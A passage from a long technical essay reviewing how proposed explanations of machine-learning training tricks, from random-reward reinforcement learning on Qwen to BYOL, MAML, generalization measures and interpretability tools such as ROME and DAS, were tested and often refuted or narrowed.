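Another possibility is *contamination*, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by showing models only the beginning of each problem. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly.

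This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, since mathematical skill would not let it guess the exact wording of a problem. But it does not show that memory caused the gain from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems. They used problems with 5 or 10 steps, 700 to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 300 to test it. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

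Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, fit this pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were too new to be in the training data, the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

However, RandomCalculation is not only newer than MATH-500 but also has no word problems, and many of its answers are long decimals, so Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. Their explanation also relies on clipping. They argue that memorized answers contain very likely tokens, which clipping strengthens, while tokens in the new arithmetic problems often have probabilities near 0.5, where clipping has little effect. In their account, random rewards bring out memorized answers through clipping. Shao and colleagues had also proposed clipping as the mechanism,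 but they thought it strengthened a habit other than recalling answers. In support, they report that Qwen still does well on familiar problems when the numbers are changed, which simple recall would not allow.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a circuit in which layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized solution and later layers adapt the activations to it. They also found that training with spurious rewards made the model better at predicting the answer's tokens but worse at predicting the prompt's. These findings could explain how Qwen retrieves answers it has seen, but not why a model would improve on new problems.

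### A starting score that was too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers had underestimated how well their models did before training, so part of the reported gain may not be real. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have started at about 64.3% on MATH-500 instead of 49.4%. If the scores after training were right, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2.

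In the LessWrong discussion of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader reasonably objected that a better test procedure might have raised the scores after training by 15 points too. Checking this would require testing each model the same way before and after training, which the critics had not done for all the models.

Qwen's score depends heavily on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in standard text, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. They concluded that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format. Shao and colleagues also reported a prompt effect in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. Putting irrelevant placeholder text before the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

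### Strong models without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with mostly the same settings and found almost the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had reported. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they considered too few to provide a useful signal. They think clipping mainly makes the model's choices less varied, and that scores can rise or fall when this happens.

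They also calculated that ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction. The correction could still matter, because under random rewards ordinary updates point in random directions and partly cancel, while a bias keeps pushing the same way. In a simple random walk, a steady push one seventeenth the size of the random steps moves about as far as they typically do after 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence that the clip isn't necessary.

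Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model. Suppose c of G responses are correct. On average, random rewards destroy this much of the useful signal:

c(G − c) / G

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so strong models should lose less. But the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, and it always equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given. The formula may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why their scores rise.

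To show that the effect is not specific to Qwen, Chen and colleagues trained a distilled Llama model, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. These results refute the idea that only Qwen models can gain. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500, so memorized answers could still explain the gains. Another of their examples, QwQ-32B, comes from Qwen's developers.

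Their main argument against contamination is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not make similar gains. Shao and colleagues had found that this model did improve under random rewards, but more slowly. *Mirage or Method?* also links such odd results to a model's existing ability at the task, measured by whether it solves a problem at least once in several attempts.

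### New problems and weaker models

The newest results make both contamination and model strength look like incomplete explanations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a non-Qwen model whose developers have released copies saved at many points during training. It used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. One copy, saved soon after the developers switched to more carefully selected training data, was weak, scoring 13.5% before the random rewards. The rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

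In a further experiment, they gave two copies of OLMo 2 the same saved responses and random rewards. The earlier copy started at 2.5% and the later one at 13.5%. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier copy | Average gain, later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many correct responses happen to get a reward. That number was the same for both learners here, so it cannot explain why the later copy gained more.

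The instruction in the prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Another copy of the model, trained on these prompts, improved its score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never exceeded 23%. Apparently the instruction was enough to bring out useful behaviour, which random updates could then strengthen.

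The gains were erratic, however. One of the most striking results, a rise from 13.5% to 80%, came from the best of 16 runs, which gained 4.5 points on average. Choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the averages are fairer evidence. Across twelve copies from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

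Mao and colleagues describe the copies that improve as having greater *reachability*, which is how far a model can improve under a given kind of training. This measurement is useful, but it doesn't yet explain how the improvement happens. They say the model may only be learning to produce answers more reliably, and they leave the details to future work.

### Why one model family misled people

All sides agree that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Any real gain must therefore come from the model's existing abilities and the information in the prompt. They also agree that the result depends on the model, and that a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen is poor evidence that it has learned new mathematics. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still call the mechanism an open question.

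Researchers disagree about the role of clipping and the relative importance of memory, coding habits and getting used to the prompt. Different explanations may be right for different models. To separate them, researchers could train several models with and without clipping, on old and newly written problems, using the same prompt and dozens of runs for each combination. Clipping would be essential if the gains on new problems disappeared only when it was off, but not if they remained.

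Much of this research used Qwen models because they were freely available and good at mathematics, so it was easy to mistake a peculiarity of Qwen for a general fact about training. Shao and colleagues retested two methods that had worked well on Qwen. One rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains it on a single example. Both improved Qwen models again, but with few exceptions they did little for the other models tested.

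Rewarding answers at random would have exposed the problem earlier. Random reward is a *null control*, a version of the experiment in which the claimed cause cannot operate. In the original experiment, rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than rewarding at random. Without the random run, researchers would have credited the whole gain to the correct rewards.

Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing results against random rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

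## How often do such explanations fail, and what would have exposed them sooner?

Internal covariate shift, gradient noise, flat minima and compression all had serious problems as explanations, but these cases don't show that most explanations of training tricks are wrong. Estimating a failure rate requires a complete list of proposed explanations, or a random sample of them, with a verdict on each, and none of the papers cited here provides one. The cases are still useful for working out which tests would have caught the errors, and a few shorter ones add to the evidence.

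### BYOL and batch statistics

*Self-supervised* methods train an image network without labels. Many of them make two altered copies, or views, of each photograph and train the network to give both similar activations. The easiest way to do this is to produce the same output for every photograph, a useless result called *collapse*. *Contrastive* methods prevent collapse by also pushing the activations of different photographs apart. BYOL, a method from 2020, avoids collapse without this push. It trains one network to predict, from one view, the output of a second, slowly changing network for the other view.

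Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht suggested in 2020 that BYOL works because of batch normalization. Batch normalization uses statistics from the whole batch, so the output for one photograph depends on the others, and this might implicitly contrast the photographs with one another. Their evidence was that BYOL failed when they removed batch normalization from parts of the network.

In *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) found an even clearer failure when they removed batch normalization. A simple classifier that used BYOL's activations recognized 74.3% of ImageNet photographs with batch normalization but only 0.1% without it, which is chance for 1,000 classes. But removing batch normalization removes all of its effects, including its control over the scale of activations.

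The team therefore separated the two effects. They passed one batch through the network, recorded each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then removed batch normalization. They kept its adjustable scale γ and offset β, which in most layers started at

γ = 1/σ and β = −μ/σ

For a neuron with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, the scale γ is 0.2 and the shift β is −2, so a raw value of 15 becomes 1. The network starts out well scaled, but during training no photograph's output depends on any other photograph. This network reached 65.7% accuracy. In a second test, the team replaced batch normalization with one method that rescales each photograph's activations separately and another that standardizes the weights. Accuracy was 73.9%, almost the original figure, which refutes the claim that BYOL needs batch statistics.

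Accuracy was again 0.1% when layer normalization, which does not use batch statistics either, replaced batch normalization throughout the network. By itself, this result could easily have been mistaken for good evidence of the hidden contrastive push.

### MAML and feature reuse

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which prepares a network to learn new tasks from a few examples. For each practice task, MAML takes one or more gradient steps from a shared set of starting weights θ:

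θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss on a few examples of that task and α is the learning rate. MAML then changes θ so that the adapted weights θ′ do better on other examples of the same task.

There are two natural explanations for why this works. Under *rapid learning*, the starting weights are so well placed that a few steps change the network's features substantially. Under *feature reuse*, the starting network already has features that suit many tasks, and only its last layer needs to adapt. Finn and colleagues described their method in both ways, although their title suggests rapid learning.

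*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether MAML's success comes from feature reuse by freezing every layer except the last while a trained network adapted to new tasks. On MiniImageNet, where each task has five classes of photographs, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The team then built a simpler method that also adapts only the last layer during training. It did about as well as MAML on standard image and reinforcement learning tasks. On these benchmarks, feature reuse accounts for nearly all of MAML's success.

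### Mutual information and large batches

A popular explanation of contrastive learning is that it preserves information. Suppose a network sees one view of a photograph and has to pick the matching view out of K candidates. Its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views' activations. This bound cannot exceed the natural logarithm of K, which is about 4.85 for 128 candidates. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, trained networks with this kind of goal and got good features for classification. They also reported that whether the goal took account of local parts of the image mattered a great deal, which was an early sign that preserving information did not fully explain the results.

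In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) held the mediator, mutual information, constant. They encoded the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits with invertible networks. The input to such a network can be recovered exactly from its output, so the true mutual information between the encoded halves is the same for any weights. Training still improved the features, and a simple classifier did better with them than with raw pixels, which gave about 85% accuracy. The team also trained an invertible network whose features were much worse than raw pixels.

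Two further experiments compared estimated mutual information with the quality of the features. A more flexible estimator, which gives a tighter bound, led to worse features. When two kinds of network reached the same estimate, the convolutional one had clearly better features, although both scored about 94% when trained with labels. These results refute the claim that maximizing mutual information is enough to produce good features. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning works by arranging examples at useful distances from each other.

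*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) also concludes that mutual information is not the fundamental mechanism. The idea persists, judging by the title of a later paper, *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025).

The claim that large batches generalize worse because of sharp minima has a different problem. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that a setting such as batch size can change both the measured sharpness and the test result without either affecting the other.

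### The cases side by side

In this table, a test counts as feasible if researchers could have run it with the methods and computers available when the explanation appeared.

| Explanation and year | Deciding test and year | Verdict | Feasible at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift (2015) | Make layer inputs unstable again (2018) | Popular version refuted | Yes |
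| Batch normalization smooths the loss surface (2018) | Track sharpness in full-batch training (2021) | Contested | Yes |
| Adam copes better with heavy-tailed noise (2019) | Remove the noise with full batches (2023) | Refuted as main cause | Yes |
| Adam learns rare words better (2024) | Train on balanced and imbalanced data of several kinds (2026) | Narrowed | Yes, but expensive |
| Warmup allows time for Adam's variance estimate to improve (2019) | Compare with a simple fixed warmup schedule (2019) | Contested | Yes |
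| Flat minima make networks generalize (1990s) | Rescale weights (2017); find flat networks that memorize (2023) | General claim refuted | Yes, for rescaling |
| Large batches generalize worse because of sharp minima (2016) | Adjust the number of updates (2017) | Contested | Yes |
| Networks generalize by compressing their inputs (2017) | Change the activation function and the estimator (2018–2019) | Contested | Yes |
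| PPO works because of clipping (2017) | Test clipping and the other code changes separately (2020) | Narrowed | Yes |
| Random rewards help through clipping (2025) | Train without clipping (2025) | Contested | Yes |
| BYOL needs batch statistics (2020) | Use other normalization (2020) | Refuted | Yes |
| MAML works by rapid learning (2017) | Freeze layers during adaptation (2019) | Narrowed | Yes |
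| Contrastive learning works by maximizing mutual information (2018) | Use invertible networks (2019) | Refuted as sufficient | Yes |
| Batch normalization helps by allowing higher learning rates (2018) | Return the learning rate to its old level (2018) | Survived in one network | Yes |
| Badly scaled starting weights prevent deep networks from training | Correct the scale without normalization (2020) | Survived | Yes |

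Most of these tests needed no new technology. The experiments on mutual information used small images of digits, and freezing layers in MAML takes little more than skipping some updates. The main exception is the controlled comparison of Adam and SGD, which needed a large number of training runs.

### An explanation that survived

The last row of the table concerns exploding and vanishing signals. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean 0 and variance v. If the average squared input is q, the sum has variance nvq. ReLU then sets about half of the sums to zero, which halves the average square. Each layer therefore multiplies the average squared signal by

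nv/2

With 100 inputs and v = 0.01, the factor is ½, so after 30 layers the average square is about a billionth of its original value. With v = 0.04, the factor is 2 and the average square grows about a billionfold. With v = 0.02, or 2/n, the factor is 1 and the average square stays the same. A similar calculation applies to gradients, which pass through the layers in the opposite direction. If they explode, a single step can ruin the network, and if they vanish, the early layers hardly learn.

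This explanation is far more specific than internal covariate shift. It defines the mediator, predicts which starting weights will cause trouble, and gives a formula for better ones. Anyone can check the scale before training. The BYOL experiment is a good test from a different setting, because correcting the starting scale raised accuracy from 0.1% to 65.7% without any normalization during training.

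The claim that bad scaling can prevent training survived, but a good starting scale is not always enough for training to succeed. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-layer ResNet without batch normalization. They set the starting weights using a method that prevents exploding gradients. The network classified 91.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with weight decay, but stayed at 10%, which is chance, without it.

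### Why famous failures overstate the rate

Most of the explanations in the table are there because someone disputed them, so we can learn little from the share of refuted rows about explanations in general. Papers that overturn a well-known idea attract attention, and a paper that confirms one may be hard to publish. Explanations that survive also tend to become background knowledge. For example, engineers now routinely choose starting weights with the right variance and seldom discuss this as a successful explanation.

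A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 30 of 100 explanations are false, and half of the false ones become famous test cases but only 5% of the true ones do. On average, that gives 15 famous failures and 3.5 famous successes, so failures make up 81% of the famous cases but only 30% of all the explanations.

Counting only known failures also understates the failure rate, because many explanations never get a serious test and some of these are surely wrong. A false explanation in an obscure paper can go unchallenged indefinitely because nobody cares enough to check it. To estimate the real rate, researchers could draw a random sample of papers from one conference, write down each paper's explanation and what would count against it, and then run the tests.

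### Testing many ideas at once

Some studies reduce the selection problem by testing a whole group of ideas in the same way. Jiang and colleagues collected more than 40 measures that might predict how well a network generalizes, including sharpness and several measures of weight size. They varied seven settings, such as batch size, depth and learning rate, giving each three possible values. They trained an image network for each of the 2,187 combinations and stopped training each one at about the same loss. Repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

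Each measure had to predict which of two networks had the larger gap between training and test performance. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs predicted correctly minus the share predicted wrongly, so random guessing scores about 0. A version of sharpness that accounts for the size of the weights scored 0.484, which means it was right about 74% of the time. The *path norm*, which combines the weights along every route through the network, scored 0.373. A well-known theoretical bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.537, so its predictions were usually wrong.

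The path norm's score is less impressive than it looks. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, with random guesses otherwise, would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. In this comparison, the depth-only measure scored 0.11, the path norm 0.311 and the version of sharpness 0.516.

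Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that an average can hide complete failures. A measure that is supposed to explain generalization should not reliably point the wrong way in any ordinary setting. They therefore judged 24 measures by their worst results instead of their averages, using pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and training ten networks with each setting. Each of the 24 was wrong every time on at least one pair of settings.

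By this standard, every measure failed. But some had low error rates in about 90% of the comparisons, and most correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. The failure rate depends heavily on whether an explanation is meant to hold in every case or only to be a useful rule. Other differences between the two studies also affect the results. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues' did not. Dziugaite's team also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from chance, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of network width.

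Zhang and Louis (2025) also report in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* that small changes in training can greatly change a generalization measure. They trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm, one such measure, as they added training data. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was nearly the same in all three setups.

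Another measure, from a family of theoretical bounds called PAC-Bayes, was less sensitive to these choices, but its values were nearly the same for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. A different kind of bound tracked the difficulty of the data. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, so it does not depend on the optimizer. This makes it stable, but it cannot explain why one way of training generalizes better than another.

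Goldblum and colleagues tested four common beliefs about neural networks, including that small weights generalize better, a common justification for weight decay. They replaced weight decay with a penalty that pulled the overall size of the weights towards a fairly large target. In one set of experiments, a ResNet-18 scored 93.5% without either penalty, 94.1% with weight decay and 94.9% with the new one. In another set, with the input images rescaled, the new penalty beat weight decay by only 0.2 points. Weight decay does help, but apparently not because small weights generalize better.

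They also tested the claim that large networks have no bad local minima (points where training gets stuck at a high loss). They started a network with weights that made it imitate a simple linear classifier. Its loss stayed at about 1.57, while the same network with ordinary starting weights reached 0.006. This refutes the literal claim, but not the practical one that training from ordinary starting weights rarely gets stuck.

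According to the third belief, which came from theory about extremely wide networks, a training step on one image should affect the network's output for another in nearly the same way throughout training. This prediction became more accurate as simple networks got wider, but less accurate for wide ResNets.

The last claim was that networks generalize better and resist deliberate attacks better if their weight matrices have low rank, which roughly means that the matrices act along few independent directions. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, a low-rank ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate than a high-rank one after ordinary training, 94.4% against 93.7%, and resisted weak attacks better. After training on attacked images, the high-rank network did better on both clean and attacked images. So their conclusion that rank matters little seems too strong, though their results do contradict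 the claim that low rank is generally better.

### Seven tests

These cases suggest seven tests for an explanation of the form "A improves C by changing B".

1. Define B and measure it. Without a measure, nobody can check whether A changes B. Internal covariate shift started out without one, and so did the hidden contrastive push in BYOL.

2. Check that B is well defined. Like sharpness, a measure may differ between networks with identical outputs, and then it cannot explain their accuracy. Zhang and Louis proved that for some networks, two different training schedules give the same predictions at every step. Under one of them, measures based on the size of the weights can grow by orders of magnitude.

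3. Break B while keeping A. This is the most direct test of whether the gain goes through B. Researchers should also measure B afterwards, to confirm that they really changed it, as in the noise experiment on batch normalization.

4. Produce B by other means. If B is enough, another method that produces it should give a similar gain. Correcting BYOL's starting scale by hand recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that scale matters, but the remaining 8.6 points must come from something else.

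5. Change conditions that should not matter. Random rewards looked like a general method until researchers tried models other than Qwen. In BYOL, Fetterman and Albrecht saw collapse when they removed batch normalization from only the last parts of the network, but Richemond and colleagues did not. The later team suspects that the choice of optimizer made the difference.

6. Give both sides equal tuning. Zhang and colleagues note that one earlier comparison of Adam and SGD used the default momentum of 0.9 for SGD, although later work suggests that SGD needs a much higher value on language models. Equal tuning does not mean equal settings. BYOL with its new normalization got its own learning rate and a weight decay 50 times smaller. If the team had kept the old settings, a failure might have shown only that they were unsuitable.

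7. Run a null control. The random reward is one example, and the depth-only measure is another. Raghu and colleagues also compared several ways of training features with features from an untrained network. Training one network on many tasks together, a popular baseline, did worse than the random features.

The third test is usually the most informative, but it is not always possible. For example, it is hard to change the sharpness of a minimum without changing anything else. In such cases, researchers may have to rely on several weaker tests, and their conclusion should be weaker.

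### How far a test should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows why some evidence matters so much more. It gives the probability that an explanation is true after we see a result:

P(true | result) = P(result | true) × P(true) / P(result)

Suppose we initially think an explanation is as likely to be true as false. The other numbers in this table are also invented, but the differences between the rows would be similar for many reasonable choices.

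| Result | Probability if the explanation is true | Probability if it is false | Our belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| The method changes the mediator | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% |
| The gain survives when we break the mediator | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8% |
| The gain disappears when we break the mediator | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% |

For the third row, the calculation is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.325 ≈ 0.08

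A method's success is very weak evidence for the explanation of why it works, because a method can work for many reasons and researchers rarely publish explanations of methods that don't work. Ioffe and Szegedy's ImageNet results therefore did little to show that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift.

In the last two rows, a gain that survives is strong evidence against the explanation, but a gain that disappears raises our belief only to 70%. This is because interfering with a network often damages it in ways unrelated to the mediator, as happened when researchers removed batch normalization from BYOL.

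The test is also weaker if the intervention breaks the mediator only partly. The gain might then have a 40% chance of surviving even if the explanation is true, so seeing it survive would lower our belief in the explanation from 50% to 40%, instead of to 8%.

### When the refutation is wrong

Refutations can fail for the same reasons as explanations. The intervention may be weaker than it looks, as perhaps with the noise in batch normalization, or the measure may be faulty, as with compression.

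A refutation can also be right about the original experiment but too broad. After Raghu and colleagues' paper, it was easy to conclude that MAML works only by feature reuse. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, suspected that this conclusion depended on the benchmark. They created tasks in which small random networks generated the right answers. The networks' early layers varied much more from task to task than the last layer did, so a learner should have to change its features.

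They measured how much MAML's features changed during adaptation, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The figure was about 0.1 on MiniImageNet. It was higher in every one of the more than sixteen versions of the new tasks, and averaged 0.36 in one of them. So MAML can change its features considerably when the tasks require it. But these were simple artificial problems, and a large change in the features does not prove that the change was useful. Freezing the early layers, as Raghu and colleagues did, would test that more directly.

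*BOIL* (2020) reverses the freezing experiment. It fixes the last layer during adaptation and changes the earlier ones. According to Miranda and colleagues, this method did better than MAML on the usual benchmarks and when the new tasks came from a different data set. Raghu and colleagues were right that MAML mostly reuses its features on MiniImageNet, but a method that has to change its features can do better there.

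## Have interpretability claims failed in the same ways?

Some well-known interpretability claims have had problems similar, though not identical, to those of explanations for training tricks. In some cases, a tool worked, but not for the published reason. In others, the experiment itself created the reported effect, or the same result also appeared in networks with random weights.

### Editing facts in the wrong layers

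A transformer alternates attention with *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called *causal tracing* to find which layers hold a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the landmark's name cuts this to 0.1%. Causal tracing then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns:

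tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy name, restored layers) − P(Seattle | noisy name)

On average, the effect was largest in early and middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues therefore built ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix in such a layer to change the model's answer. ROME worked very well, which looked like evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact they used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine different layers separately. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

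rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, edits should score higher in layers where tracing finds the fact. In layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

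These figures partly reflect how well ROME works in almost every layer. Its average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But when the team tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to force the right answer despite a noisy name, a set-up almost the same as tracing.

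Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing still shows where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where an edit would best change it.

ROME still works in layers where causal tracing finds little, just as batch normalization still worked when researchers added noise to make the layer inputs unstable. However, the noise experiment counted against internal covariate shift as the reason batch normalization works, whereas causal tracing may still correctly identify where activations carry facts. A successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

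### A patch that creates its own effect

Besides single neurons, researchers also look for meaningful *directions*, which combine many neurons. They can patch activations along one direction and leave the rest alone. If a and b are the activations from two runs and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b gives

patched activations = b + (v·a − v·b)v

A method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

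Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a toy network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, it computes

hidden activations = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Neuron h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output. Neuron h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on input 1 and patch in activations from a run on input 5.

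| Direction patched | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so they differ by about 2.83 along v. Adding 2.83 times v adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ has no effect on the output, but the change in h₂ adds 4 to it. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though h₂ is never active in normal operation. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v represents the input.

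The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found a circuit in which some attention components pass information to later ones about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP layer in block 8 lies between them but contributes little. Yet patching along a direction that DAS found in this layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%.

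To check the direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot affect the layer's output. This should make little difference if the direction is genuine, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference. They then tried the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and by 127.5% after the same check. They also replaced the MLP weights with random numbers and could still find a direction with a strong effect, so the effect does not depend on what the layer had learned.

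This may also explain the ROME result. In many middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to changing activations along one direction. That change stopped working when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. So an edit can succeed by activating a normally unused path, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

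Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the check to h₃, the neuron that really carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching only the second part from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the right answer.

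This figure depends on leaving the second part shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, both fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. Either way, the check does not distinguish the good direction from the bad one, so the reply is right about this toy network. In GPT-2, the check did separate the direction in the MLP layer from the one in the residual stream.

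Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch switched the model's answer to the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. The 46.7% figure measures the change in the log-odds of the two names, which can fall by half without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect of this size would together switch the answer. The reply makes a stronger criticism of their experiments on factual recall, in which they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and so might only have found a direction that produces the other answer.

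When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, patching switched the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two teams therefore agree about where the useful direction is, but disagree about whether to call the other one an illusion or just a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on treating MLP layers and attention as separate, meaningful units. In their toy network, choosing different axes for the hidden layer makes the illusory direction carry the signal.

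The closest parallel in training research is an experiment by Han and colleagues, who added a term to the loss to prevent flat minima. Accuracy fell, but the term could also make weights grow in a direction that had nothing to do with flatness. In both cases, an intervention changed the outcome, but perhaps not through the quantity of interest. The risk is greater with DAS, because gradient descent searches for any direction that produces the desired effect, even by a shortcut. But a direction in a trained network is much easier to take apart than a term in a training loss.

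### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers wanted to show that testing many locations produces false positives if the analysis doesn't correct for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of noise produce about 500 false positives.

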